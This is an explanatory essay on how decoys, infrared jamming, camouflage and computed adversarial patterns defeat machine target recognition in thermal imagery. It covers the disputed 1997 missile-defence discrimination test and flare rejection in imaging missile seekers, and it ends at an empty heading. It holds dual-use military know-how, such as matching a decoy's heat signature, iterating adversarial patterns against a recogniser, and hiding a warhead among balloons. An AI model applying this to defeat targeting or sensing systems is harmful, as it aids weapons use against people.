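# Decoys and infrared jamming against machine-learning target recognition

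## How machine target recognition works, and how decoys and jammers attack it

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the military term for using software to find objects in sensor data and classify them, for example as tanks, frigates or missile launchers. The data may come from a visible-light camera, a thermal imager, a radar or several of these together. The software, or recogniser, is now usually a neural network, a program whose internal numbers its developers have adjusted using many labelled examples. Armed forces use recognisers in missile seekers and drones, and to help analysts work through more imagery than they could look at unaided.

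Most of the countermeasures are older than the recognition software. A decoy is an object built to pass for a real target. Infrared jamming sends infrared energy into a sensor to overload it or corrupt what it records. Paint, netting and heated panels change how a real vehicle looks. All of these can defeat a recogniser, but for different reasons, which follow from how it turns a scene into a report.

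### From scene to decision

*The Application of Deep Learning Algorithms to Longwave Infrared Missile Seekers* (Westlake, 2021), a doctoral thesis at Cranfield University funded by the missile maker MBDA, considers a warship at sea and a missile with a thermal imager in its nose. The ship emits infrared radiation, and the air absorbs and scatters part of it. A lens focuses the rest onto a grid of detector elements, each of which produces a current in proportion to the photons it absorbs. Electronics turn the currents into a picture with one brightness number per pixel, and all later processing uses only those numbers.

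Older software searched the picture for a window whose brightness stood out from its immediate surroundings. It then cut out the shape inside and measured how elongated it was, how uneven its brightness was, and how far its edge lay from its centre. Engineers chose those measurements by hand. A convolutional neural network instead uses layers of small filters whose values come from training. YOLOv3, the network in Westlake's experiments, lays grids of cells over the image at three scales and outputs candidate boxes for every cell. Each box has a position, a size, a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of any object, and a score for each class on a fixed list.

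Most of these boxes are worthless, so the next step is to discard those that score below a threshold. Westlake set the threshold at a presence score of 0.5, then removed duplicates and took the class with the highest score. A lower threshold makes the recogniser report more of the real ships but also more buoys, rocks and waves. A miss is a real target that the recogniser does not report, and a false alarm is a reported target that is not there. Recall is the share of real targets that the recogniser reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are right. The F-score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a system scores well only if both are high.

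The confidence score invites a misreading. A score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such boxes contain a ship. It is the output of a function fitted to the training images, and for an object unlike those images nothing ties the number to a frequency in the world. (Measures of how unfamiliar an input is try to fill this gap.)

The software then tracks the target, linking detections across frames by appearance and motion so that the missile stays on one ship when another crosses its path or smoke briefly hides it. A tracker can bridge a few frames in which the detector misses the ship. It helps less against a good decoy, which tends to cause the same error in frame after frame.

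In the last step, a machine or a person acts on the output. In a missile seeker, the output becomes a steering command within milliseconds, and Westlake states explicitly that no human operator takes part. In other systems, the output is a list for an analyst. *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note by Yu and Chopra from the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, describes software that helps analysts triage growing amounts of sensor data. An analyst can remove a false alarm from the list, but a miss is harder to correct because the vehicle never appears there, and searching the raw images for it defeats the purpose of the triage.

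### What a thermal image records

Most thermal imagers work in one of two bands, the mid-wave infrared at about 3 to 5 micrometres or the long-wave infrared at about 8 to 12 (Westlake extends the latter to 14). Air transmits both bands comparatively well, while water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb much of the infrared between and around them. Objects at everyday temperatures emit strongly in the long-wave band, so a long-wave imager needs no sunlight.

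How much a surface emits at a given wavelength depends on two of its properties. Planck's law, with a correction for real materials, gives the emission M at wavelength λ as

M = ε × (C₁ / λ⁵) × 1 / (exp(C₂ / λT) − 1)

where T is the absolute temperature, C₁ and C₂ are physical constants, and ε is the emissivity, the ratio of the surface's emission to that of a perfect emitter at the same temperature. A pixel records the combined result, and nothing in that one number separates a warm surface of low emissivity from a cooler one of high emissivity. At 10 micrometres, for example, a surface at 27 °C with an emissivity of 0.95 emits as much as a surface at 37 °C with an emissivity of 0.81. (The sum leaves out radiation that the surface reflects from its surroundings, which also reaches the imager.) A decoy builder can therefore match a vehicle's brightness without matching its temperature, and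 a crew can darken a vehicle in the image with a coating that cools nothing.

A thermal image lacks much of what a person uses to identify a vehicle in a photograph. Markings and colours mostly vanish, and a steel plate at one temperature appears as a flat grey patch. The outline remains, along with the exhaust, the engine deck and any surfaces the sun has warmed. Even these features vary with the weather. A ship has a different heat pattern in Mediterranean noon sun than in an Arctic winter, and rain evens out the contrast by covering every surface with a film of water.

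Distance removes more detail from the image. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) describes long-range targets that fill only a few pixels and have no definite shape or texture. This makes a real target harder to recognise and leaves a decoy fewer features to copy.

### Where the training images come from

How well a network generalises depends on its training examples. Westlake takes a rule of thumb from a standard textbook on deep learning that a network needs about 5,000 labelled images per category for acceptable performance, and more than 10 million to match or exceed a human. Open collections of military infrared images are far smaller. The largest real long-wave set of warships he found held 2,545 images, the next three held 203, 200 and 18, and none of the four was open to other researchers. Cameras and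 sea trials are expensive, but he mainly blames security, since navies have good reason not to publish the heat patterns of their ships. Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *YOLOatr*, a study of vehicle recognition in thermal images, also attribute the shortage to confidentiality. Bouwmans and colleagues, who reviewed more than 1,000 papers, still count the lack of one large, realistic dataset among the reasons for slow progress. Armed forces may hold classified collections that surveys of this kind cannot count.

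Westlake got round the problem by generating the 972,000 images in his dataset, IRShips. He started from computer models of nine warship classes (three each of corvettes, frigates and destroyers) and one car ferry, and gave each model nine sets of surface temperatures. An engagement simulator called CounterSim then rendered the ships as a long-wave imager would record them. During training, another program pasted in seas, clouds, coastlines, icebergs and wind turbines from ordinary photographs, with their brightness rescaled to plausible temperatures.

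He tested the result on 940 real frames of one frigate leaving the naval base at Devonport, past rocks, a buoy and a built-up shore. A network trained on the rendered ships without the pasted backgrounds reached an F-score of 0.198. It raised no false alarms, but it found the frigate in only 11% of frames. Adding the backgrounds raised the F-score to 0.818 and recall to 69%. Finally, he added 8,343 visible-light photographs of ships from the web, converted to greyscale and adjusted in brightness, which raised the F-score to 0.945 and recall to 91%.

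So synthetic images can prepare a network for real ones, and in this experiment realistic backgrounds made most of the difference. But the figure of 0.945 is optimistic. It comes from one ship, filmed by one camera on one passage out of harbour. Westlake also used those frames during development, so he rightly calls them validation data. He picked the best stage of training by its score on them (the network that reached 0.818 had fallen to 0.667 eight rounds later), and he matched the brightness of the web photographs to their average and spread. A different ship on a different day might well give a lower figure.

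The frigate in the thesis belonged to the Karel Doorman class, which was not among the nine warship classes in the training set. The network had no "none of these" option, so it still gave the ship a class every time it detected it. It chose Akizuki, a Japanese destroyer, in 62% of detections and Jiangkai II, a Chinese frigate, in 30%. Similarly, unless developers train a network on decoys or add a test for unfamiliar objects, it can only classify a decoy as background or as a real target.

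An earlier recogniser, also trained on synthetic ships, learned to identify one class of frigate very successfully because the computer model of that class was poor. A network uses any feature that separates its training images, even one unrelated to ships, and an adversary who discovers that feature can easily attack the network.

### Four ways to cause an error

An attack on a target recognition system can exploit its classes, training data, network or sensor. These attacks cause different errors and require different things of the attacker.

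A decoy that mimics a target causes a false alarm when it resembles the target closely enough for the recogniser to give it the target's label. The resemblance has to hold in whatever band the sensor uses. Robitaille (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of European land force commanders, lists the visual, thermal, radar and radio signatures that a convincing decoy must copy. Robitaille notes that many decoys get the shape right but the heat wrong, or give off heat that does not change as a working vehicle's does. Some manufacturers now build heat sources into inflatable decoys. Knight (2024), in *An Overview of Decoys Used in the U.S. Military*, describes a 2023 workshop in which students and the US Army's 3rd Infantry Division designed decoys of the Bradley fighting vehicle from hardware-store materials. Separate teams worked on its look, heat and radio signals, and the designs were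 proposals for development. Robitaille also reports that image recognition is getting better at telling decoys from real equipment, but cites no measured trial of a recogniser against decoys.

A decoy's surroundings matter as well as its resemblance to a real target. In the Kosovo war of 1999, according to Robitaille, the Serbian army set up some of its inflatable bridges where there were no roads. A human analyst can notice the missing roads. A recogniser that scores boxes in an image one at a time does take in some of each box's surroundings, but it may be unable to use this clue.

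Flares launched from a ship also mimic their target, though more in heat and size than in shape. Westlake describes flares that burn for 30 to 60 seconds and form a hot cloud about as large as the ship. The crew fires them at growing distances, so that the missile mistakes one cloud after another for the ship until the real ship is out of its field of view. Citing earlier studies, he puts the success rate of infrared decoys at well over 90% until the mid-1990s and at an estimated 35 to 58% after designers added flare rejection to the seekers.

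Changing a real target's appearance exploits the training data, because the target no longer resembles the examples from which the network learned. The network then misses the target or assigns it to the wrong class. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the particular network. Safdar and colleagues showed how little change is needed by testing a network on undisguised vehicles at a greater distance than in its training images. They trained it on mid-wave images that the US Army had recorded of vehicles driving in circles in the desert, at distances of 1 to 2.5 km, by day and night. On other images from those same distances, it achieved a mean average precision of 99.6%. (Average precision runs from 0 to 100% and summarizes misses and false alarms over all thresholds; the mean is over the four classes of vehicle.) At 3 km, the mean fell to 37.7%. The T-72 tank had the highest score,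 62.2%, while the pickup truck's fell to 16.3%.

The gap is probably due in part to an inflated first number. The images are frames from one-minute videos shot at 30 frames a second, so a test image may differ little from a training image of the same vehicle. If so, the second number is the better guide to performance in unfamiliar conditions, and it reflects a change of only 500 metres in distance. Netting, added armour or a burnt-out engine would change the image further.

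Yu and Chopra used a smartphone to photograph 1/35-scale plastic models of a Bradley and an M1064 mortar carrier, and report that deliberate physical changes to the vehicles' appearance degraded a neural network's performance. Photographs of scale models differ greatly from thermal images of vehicles in the field, so the experiment is evidence that such changes impair recognition, but it gives little indication of how much.

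An adversarial pattern exploits the recognition network itself. The designer takes the recogniser, or a substitute trained to do the same job, and computes how its score responds to small changes in the brightness of each part of the target. The designer then repeatedly alters the pattern in the direction that lowers the score, within the limits of what paint, film or heating elements can produce. The aim is usually to make the recogniser miss the target, though the same procedure can be used to cause a misclassification or a false alarm. Yu and Chopra cite earlier work in which the altered image looked unchanged to the human eye, and other work in which the change was small but easy to see. Unlike ordinary camouflage, which is meant to deceive anyone who looks, a computed pattern may not fool a human observer. It may also fail against a different network, or when the viewing angle or surface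 temperature changes.

Infrared jamming can corrupt an image before it reaches the recogniser. A strong infrared beam aimed into the lens can saturate detector elements, so that their pixels stop varying with the scene. Directed infrared countermeasures (DIRCMs), which are turrets that point such a beam at an incoming missile, work this way against imaging seekers. The laser may overload part of the image or nearly all of it. The recogniser then typically misses the target or loses track of it, though a bright artefact can also cause a false alarm. More training may help a network use the undamaged part of an image, but it cannot restore what the sensor failed to record.

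Real measures often combine these. Stripes on a truck may change its appearance and, if they were computed to fool the recognition model, also act as an adversarial pattern. The difference still matters for planning a defence, because more varied training images should help against a change of appearance but would do little about a saturated detector.

### Twenty launchers and sixty decoys

Decoys can outnumber targets, so a recogniser that finds most of the targets may still produce mostly false reports. Suppose, as an illustration not based on any actual system, that an area contains 20 real missile launchers and 60 decoys, and that a recogniser flags 90% of the launchers and 50% of the decoys as launchers. It reports 48 launchers, of which 18 (37.5%) are real and 30 are decoys.

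If R real targets are flagged at rate a and D decoys at rate b, real targets make up aR / (aR + bD) of the reports. With the same rates and 20 launchers, this share changes with the number of decoys as follows.

| Decoys | Real reports | False reports | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| 36 | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| 60 | 18 | 30 | 37.5% |
| 120 | 18 | 60 | 23% |
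| 240 | 18 | 120 | 13% |

The recogniser is equally good in every row. A test that measured only how often it finds real launchers would give 90% each time, and even a test with decoys would be misleading if it used fewer than the enemy does.

Improving a recogniser helps most when it reduces the number of decoys flagged as launchers. With 20 real launchers and 60 decoys, a recogniser that flags 90% of the launchers and 50% of the decoys produces a list in which 37.5% of the targets are real. Raising launcher detection to 100% increases that share only to 40%, while cutting the rate at which decoys are flagged to 10% increases it to 75%. A higher detection threshold achieves some of that improvement, but the recogniser then misses more launchers. If the two rates fell to 70% and 20%, the list would hold 14 launchers and 12 decoys, a real share of 54%, and the number of missed launchers would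 rise from two to six.

Robitaille prices a conventional decoy at €30,000 to €150,000, so 60 would cost €1.8 million to €9 million. An attacker who fires one munition at every reported target wastes 30 munitions on decoys. Those wasted munitions are worth more than the decoys if each munition costs more than €60,000 at the lower decoy price, or €300,000 at the higher. This comparison excludes the value of launchers that survive because the attacker runs short of munitions.

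## Decoys and the infrared classifier in the 1997 missile defence test

On 24 June 1997 the United States sent an infrared sensor into space to observe a mock nuclear warhead travelling among decoys. The flight, Integrated Flight Test 1A (IFT-1A), was part of the National Missile Defense programme, which was developing an interceptor to destroy warheads by colliding with them above the atmosphere. The part that collides, the exoatmospheric kill vehicle, has to pick one object to hit. Boeing built the sensor for one candidate vehicle, and its subcontractor TRW wrote the software to distinguish the warhead from the decoys. The companies reported that the software had identified the warhead. A former TRW engineer and a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) accused them of misrepresenting the result, and official inquiries continued until 2007.

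TRW's software was a statistical classifier, not a neural network. It compared a few measurements of each object with values that engineers had predicted by simulation.

Much of the detail is public because of the dispute. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, released two reports on the same day in 2002, both titled *Missile Defense*. One covers the results and limitations of the test, and the other covers the allegations. Godfrey's *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (2007) re-examined part of the affair for the Pentagon, with access to the classified data.

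### Why light decoys work in space

Gravity accelerates a balloon and a warhead equally, so only air can separate them. Air slows an object at the rate

deceleration = ρv²CA / 2m

where ρ is the density of the air, v the object's speed, C a number that depends on its shape, A its frontal area and m its mass. A 1 kg balloon of the same size and shape as a 1,000 kg warhead slows a thousand times as fast in the same air. Above the atmosphere ρ is practically zero, and the two coast along together. An intercontinental missile spends most of its flight there. Re-entry strips away the light decoys, but a kill vehicle that works in space has to choose its target before then.

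Shape gives the sensor little help, because at long range each object is a point of light. What remains is the brightness of the point in different infrared bands, and how that brightness changes. Mass does affect temperature:

mc × (rate of change of temperature) = power absorbed − power emitted

where c is the heat capacity per kilogram. A thin balloon soon settles at the temperature where sunlight and the Earth's infrared glow balance its own emission, while a heavy warhead warms or cools slowly. An object that spins or wobbles also brightens and dims as it turns.

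A warhead and a decoy probably look different. Mike Munn, chief scientist for missile defence at Lockheed in the 1980s, told GAO the same, but added that engineers might not fully understand the differences or be able to predict them. A classifier like TRW's depends on predicting those differences.

### The objects released

GAO lists nine objects in the target cluster and compares them with those the programme released in its first three interception attempts, in 1999 and 2000.

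| Object | IFT-1A | First three interception tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mock warhead | 1 | 1 |
| Medium rigid light replica of the warhead | 2 | 0 |
| Small light replica, released from a canister | 1 | 0 |
| Small balloon, released from a canister | 2 | 0 |
| Medium balloon | 2 | 0 |
| Large balloon | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 2 |

The table omits the launch stage, which the software also had to reject. This probably explains why Godfrey counts nine decoys and the table lists eight.

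One medium balloon decoy inflated only partially and ended up out of position, and the small replica decoy moved differently than expected. The objects also did not spread out as planned, so Boeing could not check how well its sensor separated closely spaced objects.

### A warm sensor and a noisy power supply

The sensor was an array of silicon detectors that measured infrared radiation in two bands. Such detectors have to be very cold, because their own warmth adds noise to the signal. A partial blockage in the flow of coolant gas kept the array too warm. According to Godfrey, the array only got to within 1.2 to 1.5 °C of its intended temperature, and it stayed at that level only for the last 25 to 30 seconds of data collection. Over that temperature range, its sensitivity in one band varied by almost 10%.

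GAO hired sensor specialists at Utah State University to work out how much this mattered. They concluded that the heat had cut the sensor's detection range by about 7%, and that a noisy power supply had done more harm by producing signals that looked like objects. The false alarm rate was more than 200 times what Boeing's requirement allowed.

Accurate measurement of brightness matters more than range for discrimination, the programme's term for telling warheads from decoys. The sensor met Boeing's accuracy requirement in one band but not in the other. Engineers used the sensor's observations of a star of known brightness to correct its readings, but the corrections were inconsistent. The Utah State specialists did not examine whether the data were good enough for discrimination.

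The sensor sent its data to a recorder on the ground, and TRW ran the classifier on the data after the flight, so no target was selected on board. The automatic tracking software was not ready, so a Boeing engineer tracked the objects by hand. This kept most false alarms from reaching the classifier. In a fully automatic system, they could have overwhelmed the tracking.

### How the classifier ranked the objects

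The classifier reduced each object's signal to a few numbers, or features. A feature might be the average brightness in one band or the size of the fluctuations in that brightness. Silberman (1998), describing a similar classifier for a Navy interceptor, explains that the values of good features cluster tightly for objects of one class and lie far from the values for other classes.

TRW could not measure an enemy's warhead and decoys in advance, so it predicted their features. According to Godfrey, engineers simulated the signals 1,000 times, varying whatever they did not know exactly about the objects, and computed the features in each run. This gave the features' average and covariance for each object. The covariance measures how widely the features scatter and how they vary together. With two features, the predictions for one object form an ellipse on a graph. The warhead is easy to identify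 if the measured point falls near the centre of its ellipse and that ellipse overlaps little with the decoys' ellipses.

In the textbook version of this method, the distance d between a measurement x and a prediction with average μ and covariance Σ is given by

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

which for a single feature is simply the number of standard deviations between them, squared. If there are only two candidates, equally likely beforehand and with the same scatter, the probability that the object is the warhead is

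P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d²decoy − d²warhead) / 2))

As an invented example, suppose engineers predict a feature value of 10 for the warhead and 14 for a balloon, each with a standard deviation of 1. An object that measures 11 is one standard deviation from the warhead and three from the balloon, so the formula gives a 98% probability that it is the warhead. A half-inflated balloon that measured 11 would get the same probability. If a calibration error made the real warhead measure 13, its probability would fall to 2%. Both probabilities are calculated correctly, but the formula includes no check on whether the predictions are accurate.

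TRW's ranking changed abruptly partway through the data. A Pentagon criminal investigator suspected that the company had restarted the calculation to get a better result. Godfrey concluded, as earlier reviewers had, that the ranking changed because a second feature had become available at that moment. The ranking had been inconclusive with one feature, so the reported success depended on having two numbers for each object.

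### Seventeen seconds of data

In August 1997 Boeing and TRW reported that the software had distinguished the warhead from the decoys. They called the test a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent", although the same report described the cooling fault and the false alarms. In an addendum of April 1998 they disclosed in writing that they had based the claim on about a third of the signals collected. Boeing said the signals were collected over roughly 54 seconds, and according to Godfrey, TRW analysed 17 seconds of them.

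Leaving out the early data was reasonable because the sensor's temperature was still fluctuating, which interrupted the signals. The software was designed to drop its tracks and start again after an interruption.

The reasons for excluding the later data are weaker. One explanation was that objects had begun to leave the sensor's field of view, but GAO found that the excluded data included several seconds before that happened. Boeing said instead that the images were streaking as the sensor flew past the objects. GAO could not confirm that TRW had used all the data without streaks. Some critics believed there were 11 more usable seconds, in which the software would eventually have picked a decoy. Godfrey had colleagues examine the raw data, and they found about seven.

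The April 1998 addendum covered some of this later period, during which the software gave one decoy a sharply rising probability of being the warhead. The mock warhead still ranked first. A retired TRW scientist told Godfrey that the rise was an artefact of the objects' rapid motion across the field of view. This is possible, since a real kill vehicle would have flown towards the objects, not past them. But the addendum did not present the whole flight, so GAO could not tell whether another object would have ranked first in the rest of it.

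In December 1997 the contractors warned the programme office that the software could select the rising decoy as its target in the first interception test. TRW changed the model that generated the predictions, and with the new predictions the software chose the warhead. TRW had also used the actual cloud cover on the day of the flight and the recorded temperature of the sensor in its simulations. Godfrey considers this reasonable in an experiment, provided that the contractors disclosed it. But it makes the result less reliable as a forecast, because the developers had adjusted the system using the same flight on which it was scored. Westlake's best score on the Devonport frigate was optimistic for the same reason.

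Several of the predicted ellipses also changed position, size and tilt between the first analysis and the second. TRW blamed a faulty module that filled gaps in the signals, and said the fault mattered less in the second analysis because that analysis covered a shorter period. Godfrey found this mostly plausible, though he could not see how the fault explained the change in tilt of some ellipses. Only rerunning the simulations could have settled the matter, and neither he nor the earlier reviewers did so.

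### What the reviewers tested

Nichols Research Corporation, a contractor that advised the programme office, ran TRW's software on 48 simulated attacks, but never on the flight data. GAO reports that the software met its requirement in 45 of the simulations, or 94%. However, Nichols had given it perfect predictions of what each warhead and decoy would look like. The simulated attacks were also simpler than IFT-1A, because the contract required the software to handle only the simple threats that the Pentagon expected from "nations of concern" before 2010.

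Investigators doubted that Nichols was independent enough, so in 1998 the programme turned to the Phase One Engineering Team, a standing advisory group drawn from federally funded research centres. Five of its scientists took part, two from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, two from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the Aerospace Corporation. They wrote their own versions of the main steps, ran them on the flight signals and got essentially the same ranking as TRW. They judged the software well designed but fragile, because its performance could degrade significantly if the predictions did not closely match the sensor's measurements.

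The team's agreement with TRW shows that the calculation was right given its inputs, but those inputs came from the contractors. Boeing and TRW had processed the signals, and the team derived its predictions from 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. GAO therefore concluded that the team had neither proved nor disproved the claim that the software found the warhead. GAO did not repeat the analysis itself because it lacked the engineers and computers.

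The team also predicted that the software would choose correctly in the first interception test if the objects deployed as expected. The prediction could not be checked because the programme chose a kill vehicle made by Raytheon, a rival contractor, before that test.

### The charges and the replies

Nira Schwartz, an engineer, had raised her objections before the flight. TRW hired her in 1995, and she helped evaluate a planned addition to the classifier, a filter meant to extract more features from the signals. In February 1996 she told the company that the filter did not work and demanded that TRW inform the government. TRW fired her the next month. She sued under a law that lets private citizens act against fraud on the government, and later added allegations about IFT-1A.

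The filter has little bearing on the flight test, since TRW removed it from the software in October 1996, saying the kill vehicle's computer lacked the speed and memory to run it. The Justice Department declined to join the suit in 1999. A court dismissed it in 2003, partly because the Pentagon invoked state secrets and withheld documents, so the dismissal does not settle the technical question.

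In a letter to the White House in May 2000, the MIT physicist Theodore Postol argued that the objects in IFT-1A had shown no differences that the sensor could use to tell them apart, and that the simplest decoys would therefore defeat the system. He also argued that the programme and its contractors had tampered with the data to hide this. He alleged, for example, that someone had removed the half-inflated balloon from the data because it looked more like a warhead than the warhead did.

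The charges of tampering found little support. Godfrey found every medium balloon in the data that the Phase One Engineering Team had analysed. The missing object was a small decoy too faint to follow easily, and the contractors restored it in their revised report. The FBI called the claim of altered data unfounded. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*, reported that GAO had also found no fraud but had criticised the contractors' vague and favourable language. Ghoshroy (2005), who had been GAO's technical adviser on the reports, later wrote to Congress accusing the agency of suppressing evidence against the contractor, which GAO denied.

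Postol's doubts about discrimination itself have held up better. The FBI described that part of the argument as a dispute among scientists. Godfrey cleared the Lincoln Laboratory scientists of misconduct, but he also concluded that official statements that IFT-1A had demonstrated discrimination were "overly broad" and not fully supported by the data. That conclusion seems right, because the evidence shows only that two features could separate one particular warhead from known decoys during the later part of a 17-second window, using predictions that the engineers had partly adjusted after the flight.

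Postol also charged that the programme had cut the number of decoys in later tests to hide the sensor's weakness. According to GAO, an independent panel had advised the programme to show that it could hit a warhead before adding decoys. Raytheon wanted to keep all nine objects to avoid revising its software, while Boeing and TRW proposed four. The programme manager settled on the warhead and one large balloon. The panel's advice is enough to explain the reduction, but tests with one balloon could show little about the sensor's ability to tell warheads from decoys. A Pentagon assessment, *August 2000 Pentagon Report on NMD Technology* (Arms Control Association, 2000), acknowledged that data on the system's effectiveness were still limited.

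### Disguising the warhead as a decoy

All the decoys in IFT-1A flew alongside a bare warhead. An attacker can instead use anti-simulation, which means making the warhead look like a decoy, for example by enclosing it in a metal-coated balloon and releasing it among empty ones. This is easier than building a convincing replica because the attacker only has to hide the warhead's signature, not reproduce it.

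*Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), a study organised by the Union of Concerned Scientists and MIT's Security Studies Program, examined a limited attack that used one of three countermeasures. Central to its case against the planned system was anti-simulation, which disguises the warhead as a decoy, here by hiding it in one of many balloons. The balloons need not look alike. If they differ in size, coating and temperature, a classifier may distinguish each one from the rest without being able to identify the one that holds the warhead.

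If one of n balloons holds the warhead and the sensor data don't show which, any classifier picks the right one with probability 1/n, and a defender with m interceptors hits it with probability at most m/n. With 20 balloons and four interceptors, that limit is 20%. More training data or a better network would not raise it. To do better, the defender has to find a signal that the attacker failed to hide, such as heat leaking from the warhead to the balloon's skin or the effect of the warhead's mass on how the balloon moves. Another type of sensor may help.

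Another of the study's countermeasures, a cooled shroud around the warhead, is instead meant to make the warhead harder to detect. By Planck's law, a surface at 77 kelvin (−196 °C) emits about a millionth as much radiation at 10 micrometres as the same surface at 300 kelvin (27 °C). The kill vehicle might then detect the warhead too late to steer into it, or not at all.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' summary of *Countermeasures* (2000) concludes that the missile defence system would be ineffective against even limited attacks by emerging missile states. The programme replied that it did not expect such countermeasures from those states. Kadish (2000), the general in charge, told Congress that the system was meant to stop a limited attack with "unsophisticated countermeasures" from countries such as North Korea, Iran and Iraq.

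The two sides disagreed mainly about what an attacker could build. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed to a 1999 US intelligence estimate that countermeasures would be available to emerging missile states. In the Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System*, a member of the study's panel explains its premise that a country's countermeasures would match the skill it needed to build a long-range missile. The objection is that this premise sets no upper limit on the attacker's skill, and that a design that is workable on paper has not been tested. IFT-1A partly supports the objection, since even the American programme could not get both medium balloons to inflate. But a failed balloon is also an unexpected object, and the Phase One Engineering Team feared that unexpected objects would defeat the software.

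In 2025, an American Physical Society study group that examined defence against North Korean missiles still considered countermeasures to interception in space an unresolved problem.

### What would change with a neural network

A neural network could replace TRW's hand-chosen features. It would take each object's whole brightness curve in both bands and learn from examples which patterns separate warheads from decoys. It might detect a slow drift in temperature or an irregular wobble that two summary numbers don't capture, and it would not require the features to follow an elliptical distribution.

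The network's training examples would still have to come largely from simulation, because real flights are few and no one can film an enemy's warhead in space beforehand. Its accuracy on simulated signals therefore calls for the same caution as Nichols's 45 out of 48. If the test signals come from the same simulator as the training signals, the score measures how well the network has learned the simulator. A more informative test would change the simulator between training and testing. The change could be a half-inflated balloon, a sensor one degree warmer, a type of decoy the network has never seen or, most informative of all, a warhead inside one of the balloons.

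A network would also be harder to audit. TRW's ranking used only two features, so Godfrey could plot both and trace a jump in the ranking to the arrival of the second. Such a simple check would rarely be possible with a network that uses thousands of learned values.

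## Flares against missile seekers that recognise aircraft

An aircraft releases flares to draw a heat-seeking missile away from itself. The seeker, which is the sensor and software in the missile's nose, then has a few seconds to pick out the aircraft among several hot objects. The sensor in IFT-1A recorded only points of light, but an imaging seeker forms a picture that gains detail as the missile approaches. Its software can therefore compare shapes as well as brightness. Armed forces keep the performance of in-service missiles secret, and the published tests rely on emulators and simulated images.

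### From a spinning mask to a picture

Early seekers had a single detector and formed no picture. *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures* (White, 2012), a text for US Navy courses on electronic warfare, explains that they found a target's direction with a reticle, a small disk with transparent and opaque segments. The disk spun in front of the detector and chopped the incoming radiation into pulses, whose timing relative to the disk's rotation gave the direction of the source. The segments were about as wide as the image of a distant aircraft. A sunlit cloud covered several segments at once, so its signal varied less than an aircraft's.

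When two hot objects are in view, a seeker of this kind tracks their average position, weighted by brightness:

x = (I₁x₁ + I₂x₂) / (I₁ + I₂)

where I₁ and I₂ are the brightness of the aircraft and the flare in the seeker's band, and x₁ and x₂ are their positions. If the flare is four times as bright as the aircraft and 10 metres away from it, the seeker aims at a point 8 metres from the aircraft. As the flare falls behind, it drags this point along until the aircraft leaves the field of view. Most infrared missiles cannot search for a target again after launch, according to White, so at that point the flare has won.

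A flare therefore had to outshine the aircraft while still close to it, separate slowly enough for the seeker to follow, and burn until the aircraft was out of view. A cartridge of magnesium and Teflon about 15 centimetres long could do all this.

Later designs swept a narrow field of view across the scene, which gave them a crude picture. Imaging seekers replace the single detector with an array, which in the American AIM-9X has 128 × 128 elements. *Modeling countermeasures to imaging infrared seekers* (Cox, Batten and colleagues, 2004), a study from the British defence laboratory Dstl, attributes the rapid spread of imaging seekers partly to civilian demand for infrared cameras and to faster processors.

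### What gives a flare away

A flare is small, so it must be very hot to outshine an aircraft, and this gives it a different infrared colour from the aircraft. By Planck's law, a surface at 2,000 °C emits five times as much at 2.5 micrometres as at 4.5, while a surface at 600 °C emits about equally at both, assuming each surface has the same emissivity at both wavelengths. A seeker that measures both bands can reject the object with the higher ratio of short-wavelength to long-wavelength emission, however bright it is. Aircraft can counter such seekers with decoys made of pyrophoric material, which reacts with the air and matches the aircraft's spectrum better, though it is usually less intense.

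A flare brightens very quickly after release, which also helps a missile distinguish it from an aircraft. White considers this too weak a clue to identify a flare by itself, but a missile can use it to trigger other checks. A flare that brightens slowly may not trigger them.

An infrared image also shows the shape of a heat source. *Anti-Interference Aircraft-Tracking Method in Infrared Imagery* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) models a flare as a single peak of brightness that fades evenly in all directions. An aircraft has several peaks, from its engine, its rear fuselage and the skin heated by the airflow.

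Motion is an imperfect way for a seeker to tell flares from aircraft. A flare slows sharply and falls away, but a seeker that only receives radiation measures direction, not distance. Guo, Lan and Xi (2025) say in *Hybrid Point-Group Target Tracking Using Angle-Only Measurements with Decoy Flares* that the resulting tracks of aircraft and flares are too similar to distinguish.

These checks made the ordinary flare less effective, since its main advantage was brightness, but flares remained useful. Crews can release several types together, and White notes that a combination that fails at a range of 10,000 feet (about 3,000 metres) may still save the aircraft at 2,000 feet (600 metres).

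### The Canadian emulator

Researchers began studying these seekers before they could obtain the missiles. Morin and Lessard (1999), in *Development of an infrared imaging seeker emulator for countermeasure studies*, describe an emulator built by the Canadian defence laboratory at Valcartier. It was a mid-wave infrared camera on a motorised mount, with fast processors that analysed the images and kept the camera pointed at the target. The laboratory wrote a tracking algorithm to reject flares and tested it with hardware in the loop, which connects real equipment to a simulated engagement.

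Probabilistic neural networks were an early candidate for the decision between aircraft and flare. Such a network stores labelled examples and scores a new object x for each class c:

score = (1/n) × Σ exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2σ²)

Here the xᵢ are the n stored examples of class c, each reduced to a list of features, and σ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. The method assigns the object to the class with the higher score. It does not assume, as TRW's method does, that the features of a class form an ellipse. But like Westlake's network, it has no "none of these" option, so it picks a class even for a new kind of flare that scores almost zero for both classes.

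Dstl used a computer model called Fly-In for similar work. Cox and colleagues reported that existing countermeasures could be very effective against imaging seekers by defeating their image processing. They had measured real flares in several infrared bands, but had no missile of this type to examine. Their finding therefore depends on how closely the modelled software resembled that in a real missile.

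### How a learned classifier sorts the hot regions

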